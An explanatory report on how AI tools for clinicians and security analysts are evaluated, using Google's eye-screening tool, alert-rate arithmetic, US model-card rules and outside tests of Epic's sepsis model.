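# Evidence that AI tools work for security analysts and clinicians: documents, scripted tests and field use

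## Operators, tools and three kinds of evidence

Hospitals and security operations centres (SOCs) buy artificial intelligence (AI) tools for people who work in shifts, under time pressure and with a steady load of alerts. A SOC is a team, often on duty around the clock, that examines and responds to alerts about possible attacks on computer systems. Its AI tools sort alerts, summarise logs and suggest what to do next. The medical counterpart is clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician a warning, score or suggestion about a particular patient. In both settings, the operator is the person who uses the tool during a shift, such as a security analyst, nurse, clinical officer or doctor.

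There are three kinds of evidence about whether such a tool works: documents written by its developers, tests on prepared material, and studies of operators using it in real work. They can lead to different conclusions, as they did for a Google tool that analyzes photographs of the eye.

### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom only 200 are retinal specialists. Half of those specialists practise in Bangkok. In 2013 the health ministry set out to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients, but it reached fewer than half each year, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019).

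Before clinics had Google's tool, a nurse photographed the retina and a specialist elsewhere read the picture. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, found that nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and results typically took another one to two weeks. The tool could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

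Its laboratory results were strong. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues ran it on stored photographs of 7,517 patients from the Thai programme, a different population from the one Google had trained it on. The tool found 97% of cases serious enough to refer, while the programme's own graders had found 74%. It raised slightly more false alarms than they did. However, specialists rechecked mainly the images on which the tool and grader disagreed. The team estimated that if specialists had rechecked every image, the figures would have been 86% for the tool and 61% for the graders. The team also left out 4,595 of 29,943 images because the grader, the tool or both had judged them unreadable, and acknowledged that this may have made the tool's results look better.

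When an image turns out to be unreadable in a clinic, a patient is sitting in front of the camera. Beede's team visited eleven clinics over eight months, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the tool rejected more than a fifth of their images.

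At first, a patient whose image the tool refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were most frustrated when the tool rejected an image in which they saw no disease, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it. The tool also had to upload each image to remote servers, so slow connections caused delays. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. in a clinic that managed ten screenings in two hours. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the time, cost and travel a referral could involve, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

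In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) described how the fieldwork led the team to change the protocol so that eye specialists looked at unreadable images, together with the patient's records, before asking anyone to travel. Nurses also saw benefits in the tool. They could identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner, and several hoped it would back up their own readings in front of doctors who dismissed them.

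Accuracy held up fairly well in live use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with a retina specialist checking every image as a safeguard. The tool caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases and the specialists caught 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The 91.4% is not directly comparable with the 97% figure because the target here was more severe disease. Yuan and Lee (2022), two ophthalmologists commenting on the study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, called better attendance after referral and a lighter load for human graders "implied but unproven", and a clinic gains little from more referrals if the health system has no specialists to receive them.

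*AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports a later trial of attendance in Tanzania, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among patients who needed a specialist, 35.9% attended within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. Attendance was nearly twice as high with AI, but almost two in three patients in that group still did not attend within eight weeks.

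Google's tool has meanwhile come into wider use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients after the tool had screened more than 600,000. Among readable photographs, the tool correctly graded 97.0% of severe cases, and it still referred the few it graded too low. The sample excluded images on which the three expert graders disagreed, probably including some of the hardest. The tool classed 20.9% of the photographs as unreadable, compared with 13.1% for the experts. Among patients over 60, the tool's share was about a third.

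So the problem the Thai nurses faced persists. It also occurs in richer countries. MDedge reported in 2024 on a study at Temple University in Philadelphia in which photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics. Google has licensed the model to partners who aim to carry out 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. At the rate seen in India, more than a million of those screenings would end without a reading.

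### A shift in a SOC and on a ward

A screening nurse at least deals with one patient and one question at a time. Security analysts and ward staff seldom do.

An analyst starting a shift in a security operations centre (SOC) inherits a queue of alerts. Each alert means that a rule or model has found a match, such as a login from an unusual country or a program that has begun to encrypt files. The analyst decides from partial records whether to close the alert, investigate it or pass it to a more senior colleague, while new alerts keep arriving. These records often lack the fact that would settle the question. For example, a login from abroad may belong to an employee on holiday, and only that employee can confirm it.

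Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed SOC staff for *99% False Positives*. Participants attributed most alarms to "benign triggers", where the detector had matched its rule correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation in that organisation. People can disagree about whether such an alarm counts as an error, which is a serious problem for measuring accuracy.

Drew, Harris, Zègre-Hemsey and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, logged every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the about 12,700 alarms for abnormal heart rhythm that they examined, 89% were false. Intensive care is the extreme case, but nurses on ordinary wards also handle drug rounds, call bells, relatives' questions and doctors'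 requests, and each of these can interrupt the others.

When a shift ends, handover usually consists of a short conversation and a few notes. If the notes leave out an unfinished investigation or a pending blood test, the next person starts without knowing about it. A tool that does well for an undisturbed tester with a complete record may do worse under these conditions. Or it may help more, because a tired person with incomplete information has more to gain.

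### Documentation, scripted evaluation and field study

Documentation is what the developer writes about a tool. It includes model cards (short standard summaries of how a developer built and tested a model), fact sheets, and statements of the tool's accuracy, intended use and known limits. Often only the developer has this information. For example, Google trained its model on high-quality scans, and knowing this might have prompted a careful buyer to ask about the lighting in the clinics.

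A scripted evaluation tests a tool on material prepared in advance, such as a benchmark, a written patient case or a staged attack, in which testers imitate the methods of real hackers. Its main advantage is that testers have the ground truth, the correct answer against which they judge the output. In a staged attack, for example, they know where the attack is because they put it there. They can also run the same test on every product, and no patient is harmed if the tool fails. The weakness is that whoever prepares the material decides what it contains. Documentation and scripted evaluations together make up pre-deployment evidence, since developers and testers produce both before operators rely on the tool.

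A field study examines the tool in real work, through observation, usage logs, operational records or a randomised trial. It can catch problems that nobody thought to script, like the nurses who steered patients away. But its results may be confounded, meaning that a difference between groups other than the tool could explain a difference in results. For example, if a hospital's best-staffed wards adopt a warning tool first and then record fewer deaths than the others, the staffing may be the reason. Ground truth is also often missing, because a SOC that closes a real attack as harmless may never find out. Constant use doesn't show that a tool is accurate, since operators may use it because they like it or because their managers expect it.

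Several stages lie between the laboratory and full use:

- External validation measures a tool's accuracy on data from a place that did not build it. The 2019 Thai study did this with stored images.
- In silent mode the tool runs on live data but operators do not see its output. A silent run in Thailand would have exposed the rejected images. It could not have exposed how nurses and patients reacted to them.
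- In a pilot, operators at a few sites use the output, usually with a safety net. The specialists who reread every image in the 2022 study were one.
- In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, operators or sites get the tool. With enough of them, the groups should differ in little else, which takes care of most confounding.

Developers do not always gather the three kinds of evidence in order, and many tools lack one or more. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*, a 2024 review, uses Google's eye tool to illustrate the "AI chasm", the field's term for the gap between a scientifically sound algorithm and a useful application.

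### Four questions inside "does it work?"

People who ask whether a tool works may be asking whether its output is correct, whether the operator uses it well, whether the work improves, or whether the outcome improves. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to the next.

The Thai tool's output was mostly correct on the images it accepted. Some nurses used it to refer patients sooner, while others struggled with its quality filter. The work sped up where the light and connection were good and slowed down where they were not. The Thai and Indian studies did not count how many people kept their sight. The Tanzanian attendance figure comes closer to measuring that outcome, because a patient who never reaches a specialist cannot benefit from a correct reading, but it does not show whether those who attended kept their sight.

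Researchers use different measures to answer the last two questions. A process measure records how the work was done, such as its speed or the quality of the notes. An outcome measure records what followed, such as deaths or breaches. Outcomes matter more but are much harder to study. Serious breaches are rare in any single organisation, so a SOC could use a tool for a year without having one to count, and would naturally report how fast its analysts closed alerts instead. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the speed as evidence of fewer breaches.

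### Why most alerts about rare events are false

How often a tool's output is correct depends on the measure. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the tool's alerts that are correct. Operators experience PPV most directly because they see the alerts.

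Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds excellent. It watches 10,000 events, of which 10 are real attacks.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless event | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 9 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 1% of 9,990 harmless events, which is about 100. The PPV is 9 divided by 109, or roughly 8%. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the analysts spend about 18 hours checking alerts, including an hour and a half on real attacks.

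In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of real cases among all events:

PPV = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the false-positive rate has the most effect on the PPV. Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV in the example only to about 9%, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would raise it to 47%. The mix of cases matters just as much. On a benchmark with 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless events, the same tool produces 4,500 true alerts and 50 false ones, a PPV of 99%. Any PPV from a scripted test therefore needs to be reported with the share of real cases in the test material.

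In the Indian eye data, Brant and colleagues measured a PPV of 50.7% for severe retinopathy, which 3.7% of patients with readable photographs had. The PPV was higher, at 67.9%, for a broader category of sight-threatening disease that 10.1% had, although the tool was slightly worse on both sensitivity and false positives for that category. A PPV near 50% is acceptable in screening, where a false alert leads to one unneeded specialist visit and a miss may lead to the loss of an eye. The PPV is much lower for rarer targets such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that ward software looks for all day.

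Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the chance that the tool scores a random real case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing models because it does not depend on the alert threshold or on how rare the target is. For the same reason, a buyer can learn little about workload from it. If the tool in the example gives only a yes or a no, its AUC is about 0.95 (counting ties as half), but 92% of its alerts are false.

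### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the decline in operators' attention to alerts after many false ones. Layman and Roden (2023) tested part of this idea in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, asking participants to judge simulated security alarms. Half of the alarms were false in one group and 86% in the other. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer at the median, and its median precision, the share of its "real attack" verdicts that were right, was 47% lower.

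Much of the fall in precision could come from the higher share of false alarms rather than from fatigue. An analyst who recognises 80% of true alarms and wrongly believes 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when half the alarms are false. When 86% are false, the same analyst's precision drops to about 39%, even with no loss of attention. The share of real attacks caught is a better measure of attention, and Layman and Roden found no significant difference in it between the two groups. Over one session, false alarms took up time, but there was no clear sign that people stopped looking.

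Results may differ over months of work. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards, Nosal and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and it fell further as more of the reminders were repeats. The data are observational, and clinicians were surely right to ignore some of the reminders. Still, the pattern fits fatigue better than the laboratory result does, and it comes from clinicians doing their ordinary jobs.

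Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has the opposite effect, and a tool that is usually right may well encourage it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast X-rays, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

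The advice was wrong for 12 of the 40 images, a higher error rate than any hospital should tolerate, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the size of the effect could be different on a real shift. The direction of the effect is hard to dismiss, since even the most experienced group lost more than a third of its correct answers. Many AI tools are sold with the assurance that a human makes the final decision, but that assurance is weaker if the AI's advice sways the human's judgement.

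## US rules on what developers of clinical AI must disclose

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to write about an AI tool, but since January 2025 a federal rule has set part of the content for many tools in American hospitals. The rule, HTI-1 (short for "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability"), was issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services that runs the certification scheme for electronic health record software. A developer that supplies a predictive tool with certified software must describe the tool's purpose, training data and accuracy in a model card.

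In October 2026 ONC finalised another rule, HTI-5, which removes that duty. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives 28 December as the date of the change, so as of early December 2026 the duty still formally applies for about three more weeks.

### Which tools HTI-1 covers

Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. In ONC's 2021 survey data, reproduced in Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having a certified record system.

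HTI-1 applies to what ONC calls a predictive decision support intervention. *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations* (2024) quotes the definition: technology that derives relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. A sepsis alert trained on past patients' data qualifies, but a committee-written rule that flags potassium results above a set level does not, because it isn't derived from training data. Large language models probably also qualify when a certified developer supplies them for decision-making, according to Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI*.

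ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that a developer that includes a predictive tool in its certified product must describe the tool, even if another company built it. But if a hospital buys a tool elsewhere and connects it to the record system, the record system's developer does not have to describe it, even when the tool reads the system's data and shows its score on the same screen. A doctor could therefore see two similar alerts side by side, only one of which has a model card.

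### What a ward doctor could learn from a model card

ONC calls each required item a "source attribute". A predictive tool has 31, under nine headings, and ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) describes them in detail. The table applies the official list to an imaginary sepsis alert on a medical ward.

| Heading (items) | What the developer states | What the doctor can conclude | What remains unknown |
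|---|---|---|---|
| Output (4) | Developer, funder, the value produced and its type | The score is a predicted chance of sepsis within, say, six hours | Whether this patient has sepsis |
| Purpose (4) | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | The alert is for adults and should prompt a review | Whether the extra reviews help patients |
| Cautions (2) | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | Scores just after surgery deserve less trust, if the developer lists that limit | Limits that the developer missed |
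| Training data (4) | Who was in the data, which personal traits the model uses, and how relevant the data are to the place of use | Patients over 85 were scarce | How much worse the tool is for them |
| Fairness work (2) | Steps to make the output fair and reduce bias | The developer looked for bias | Whether bias remains |
| External validation (4) | Where, how and on whom someone tested the tool elsewhere, and who did it | Whether an outsider has tested it | How it performs in this hospital |
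| Performance (5) | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's own and outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes | How well the tool picked out past patients | How many of tonight's alerts are false |
| Monitoring (4) | How often someone rechecks accuracy and fairness, and any local results | Whether anyone is likely to notice a decline | What has changed since the last check |
| Updates (2) | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects faults | A familiar tool may have changed | Whether the latest change was an improvement |

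The entries on performance are the easiest to misread, because positive predictive value (PPV) falls where the target condition is rarer and few doctors would recalculate it during a shift. For example, if the card gives a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 30%, from hospitals where 6% of patients developed sepsis, the PPV is about 12% on a ward where 2% do.

Under HTI-1, developers may also state that no information is available for some of the most useful entries, which cover external validation, accuracy on outside data, effects on patient outcomes and accuracy at the local hospital. ONC set no minimum accuracy. A developer could therefore comply fully with a card for a poor tool that no one had tested outside the hospital where it was built.

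The ward doctor may not see the card. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health IT association HIMSS, describes the information as available to end users by direct display or a link. But the regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires only that the software give access to "a limited set of identified users". A hospital could choose its AI committee and leave out the ward doctor. HTI-1 also does not require developers to publish the cards, only a summary of how they manage the risks of their tools. A researcher or a hospital comparing rival products therefore has no right to see the cards.

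### ONC's decision to remove model cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement for model cards as part of a much larger cut to the certification scheme. Healthcare Dive reported that the proposal would drop 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria and revise seven. The model card requirement was in one of the seven.

The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change, and summarized and answered ONC's four reasons for it. ONC argued that clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, that the expected savings and benefits had not appeared, that other healthcare technology companies do not have the same duty, and that removing the duty would encourage innovation. On the first point, ONC wrote that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" having opened or edited a source attribute.

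ONC's claim is weaker than it sounds. Any record of who opened a card would be in a hospital's or developer's logs, which they have little reason to publish. The cards had also existed for only a year when ONC made the claim. And doctors on the ward were never the only intended readers. Nonalgorithmic notes that some commenters on the proposal said the main readers are the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety.

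California's evidence has gaps too. Its inquiry into hospital algorithms found that many hospitals relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and knew little about how the vendor had built it. The inquiry began in August 2022, more than two years before the cards became compulsory, so it shows that hospitals needed information but not whether the cards supplied it. California also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The respondents were members of a group that promotes responsible AI, and rating transparency as important takes less effort than reading a model card. The coalition's introduction of its own model card in 36 health systems is more persuasive, because health systems have to put work into using one.

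A study of whether the cards had changed what hospitals bought or how doctors treated patients would have settled the matter, but neither side cited one.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record systems, was "pleased" that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations in the final rule, but its statement did not mention model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on model cards opposed removing them.

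ONC's final rule removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, revised seven and kept 39 intact, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). It still removed the model cards, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and keep the descriptions up to date. The department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, with no separate figure for the cards.

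From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 items will have to ask for them, preferably in the purchase contract and again at each update. A large hospital group can probably insist, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people to read the answers. Small rural hospitals gained the most from the rule that required developers to give everyone this information.

ONC says the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The discrimination rule applies mainly to hospitals and clinicians, who must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use traits such as race or sex and to reduce any resulting discrimination. They will often need the developer's help, and removing model cards makes that help harder to get.

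### What the FDA asks before and after sale

The FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device, and many decision-support tools do not. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or with general medical knowledge. It must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

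FDA guidance on the fourth condition recommends that developers explain in plain language a tool's intended use, its inputs, the logic of its algorithm and the data behind it. A developer who explains a tool well enough may not have to submit it for review.

In its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. It treated software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, because a clinician in an emergency has little time to check the reasoning. It also treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed this second rule in revised guidance, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the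 other conditions.

Most developers of tools that do count as devices use a route called 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. For an image-reading tool, they often do this by testing it on stored images, with experts supplying the ground truth. The FDA sees far more of the evidence than a model card would contain. It can also refuse clearance, whereas ONC never had the power to block a poor tool that had an accurate model card. But developers can often get clearance without a trial in live care, and the public sees only a summary.

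Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning of it. The manufacturer must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. These rules work reasonably well for an infusion pump that stops, but poorly for a prediction model. When a model misses a case of sepsis, the patient looks like any other patient who became ill, and staff may have no reason to suspect the software.

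In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect a decline in performance when patients, equipment or clinical practice change. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that a discussion paper followed in August 2026, on the "unique risks" and possible benefits of generative AI in patient care. Both are requests for comment and impose no duty on developers.

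### How complete the documents are, and which devices developers recall

*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) checked the documents for 12 models from Epic, a leading American supplier of hospital record systems, against 220 items from 15 published guidelines on how to report a prediction model. The median document contained 39% of the items that applied to it. The documents usually gave the intended use and an AUC, but often left out external validation and the handling of missing data.

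The study predates HTI-1, so it shows what a large developer wrote when it had more freedom to choose. Developers return to roughly that position on 28 December. A low score does not prove that a model is poor, because the list has 220 items and some, such as external validation, matter much more than others.

The public documents from FDA review are also incomplete. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read the FDA's public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Only 46.1% contained detailed performance results. The FDA may have seen some of the missing data in confidential files, but that does little to help a hospital judge whether a device suits its own patients.

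Recalls offer a rough check on what happened after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records, and found 182 recalls of 60 devices, about 6% of the total. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

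This is consistent with the view that some devices reach the market with too little testing, but does not prove it. A recall may involve only a software correction, with no device leaving the hospital. Widely sold devices have more users to notice faults, and large companies may be better at reporting them. The 94% without a recall are not all sound either, because wrong results can go unreported when there is no obvious fault.

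### What only the developer can state

These gaps are more a reason to improve the documents than to do without them. A hospital can measure a tool's accuracy on its own patients, but those measurements cannot show what the developer intended the tool to do, whose data it was trained on, or which version is running.

A tool's intended output can be more important to disclose than any accuracy figure. California's letter refers to the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, but Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower at the same level of illness. The algorithm therefore failed to select many Black patients who were sick enough to qualify. A buyer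 who tested only how well it predicted costs could have been satisfied, but a statement that the output was a cost would have given a careful reader reason to worry.

The version matters because each test covers only one version. An independent study from 2024 may no longer apply if the developer retrained the model in 2025. The FDA now lets developers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, so even a cleared device can change without a new review.

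The main weakness of documents is that the developer who writes them also wants to sell the tool. Hospitals later found that Epic's sepsis model was much less accurate than Epic had stated. California also cites the Texas attorney general's settlement with a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products. HTI-1 required developers to fill in the card, but readers could not check its figures.

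Another limit of even an honest and complete card is that its author cannot know what will happen once people use the tool. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps to decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, which means the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI did not. The AI was not necessarily wrong each time, since it may have referred any unclear request to them. But a hospital or regulator can learn how often people change the result only from records of use, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to get the WISeR records.

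### What a SOC buyer receives

No federal rule like HTI-1 requires the seller of a security tool to describe its training data, false alarms or external tests. A SOC buying a tool typically receives a product sheet, technical manuals, a demonstration and whatever test results the vendor chooses to publish. Many vendors also supply a "SOC 2" report (here "SOC" does not stand for security operations center), in which an auditor assesses how the company protects its customers' data. The report contains little evidence about whether the product detects attacks.

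Some vendors disclose more. Microsoft, for example, publishes answers to questions about the intended uses and limits of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for analysts. When a tool runs on another company's large language model, that company may have published a model card. But the card describes the general model, before the security vendor has added its own instructions, data sources and filters, so a SOC cannot use it to estimate how many false alerts to expect.

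General consumer law forbids deceptive claims. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Evolv, which sells AI scanners that look for weapons at the entrances to schools and other buildings, alleging false claims about their accuracy. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. But the law penalizes false claims after the sale and does not require vendors to give buyers any performance figures beforehand.

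Unlike medical developers, security vendors have one good reason not to disclose everything. A public list of the attack methods a tool fails to detect would help attackers. A vendor can instead show the list to buyers under a confidentiality agreement. This risk does not justify withholding the version number, the kinds of organisation in the training data or the number of alerts per day at a customer of similar size.

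## The Epic sepsis model: vendor figures and hospital measurements

Epic's sepsis model may be the most widely installed machine learning tool in health care, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It runs inside Epic's record system and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose, a doctor or nurse gets an alert. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022. Outside researchers have since tested the two versions on more than a million hospital stays and emergency visits, and their results can be compared with Epic's own figures.

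### Version 1 at Michigan

Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model is a logistic regression. This formula weights items from the patient's record, such as age, test results and medication, adds them up and turns the sum into a score. Epic built it from data on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's information sheet for customers gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

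Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked this against 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They found an AUC of 0.63. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Their totals give this table:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
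|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Of the 6,971 stays with alerts, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. If staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they checked the patient every time the score was high, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would make 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

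Many of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged gained nothing from the alert, because their doctors gave antibiotics in time anyway (before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards). Only 183 of them did not get timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, 60% were treated in time, according to Healthcare Innovation, which leaves about 680 who were not. In total, roughly 870 patients with sepsis got antibiotics late or not at all. A warning could have helped these patients most, but the model flagged only 21% of them, slightly more than the 17% it flagged among patients who never had sepsis.

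### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the 2021 study, gave two reasons why its results differed from Epic's in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and even departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed might never receive the billing code, and would then count as not having sepsis. In effect, Epic trained the model to predict the cases that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them.

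The model's inputs included antibiotics, which added to the problem. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The orders enter the record and the next score goes up. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An accuracy test counts this as a correct prediction three hours ahead, although the doctor learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage. The inputs contain information about the answer that would be missing when a prediction is most useful.

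In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such traces. They recalculated the results for 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan several times, each time discarding more of the late predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
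| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a substance that often rises in severe sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Most tests of sepsis models stop at the second row of the table, so they still include many predictions made after a doctor had begun to act. Before a blood culture order, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance. Before any sign of treatment, the model flagged only 20% of the patients who later had sepsis.

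Leakage does not explain the whole fall, because less information is available early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any of the doctors' orders. When they discarded predictions made after treatment had begun, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This comparison suggests that more than half of Epic's drop could come from the difficulty of predicting early, and the rest from leakage. Whatever the cause, the score gives little help to a doctor who has not yet suspected sepsis.

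### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold. Epic said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it.

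Different staff may well need different thresholds, but a higher one would have caught fewer than a third of the cases. It also could not have improved the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The threshold of 6 was less hypothetical than Epic suggested, since Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen the same score for its alerts.

Epic also argued that clinicians recognise many septic patients unaided and that the model exists to find the harder ones. TechTarget quotes the company as saying that the model can identify patients up to four hours earlier than clinicians, and that in real use it would probably have caught 183 patients whose treatment was late. The model would have issued 6,971 alerts to find them, or 38 for each of the 183, and no alert for roughly 680 other patients whose treatment was late.

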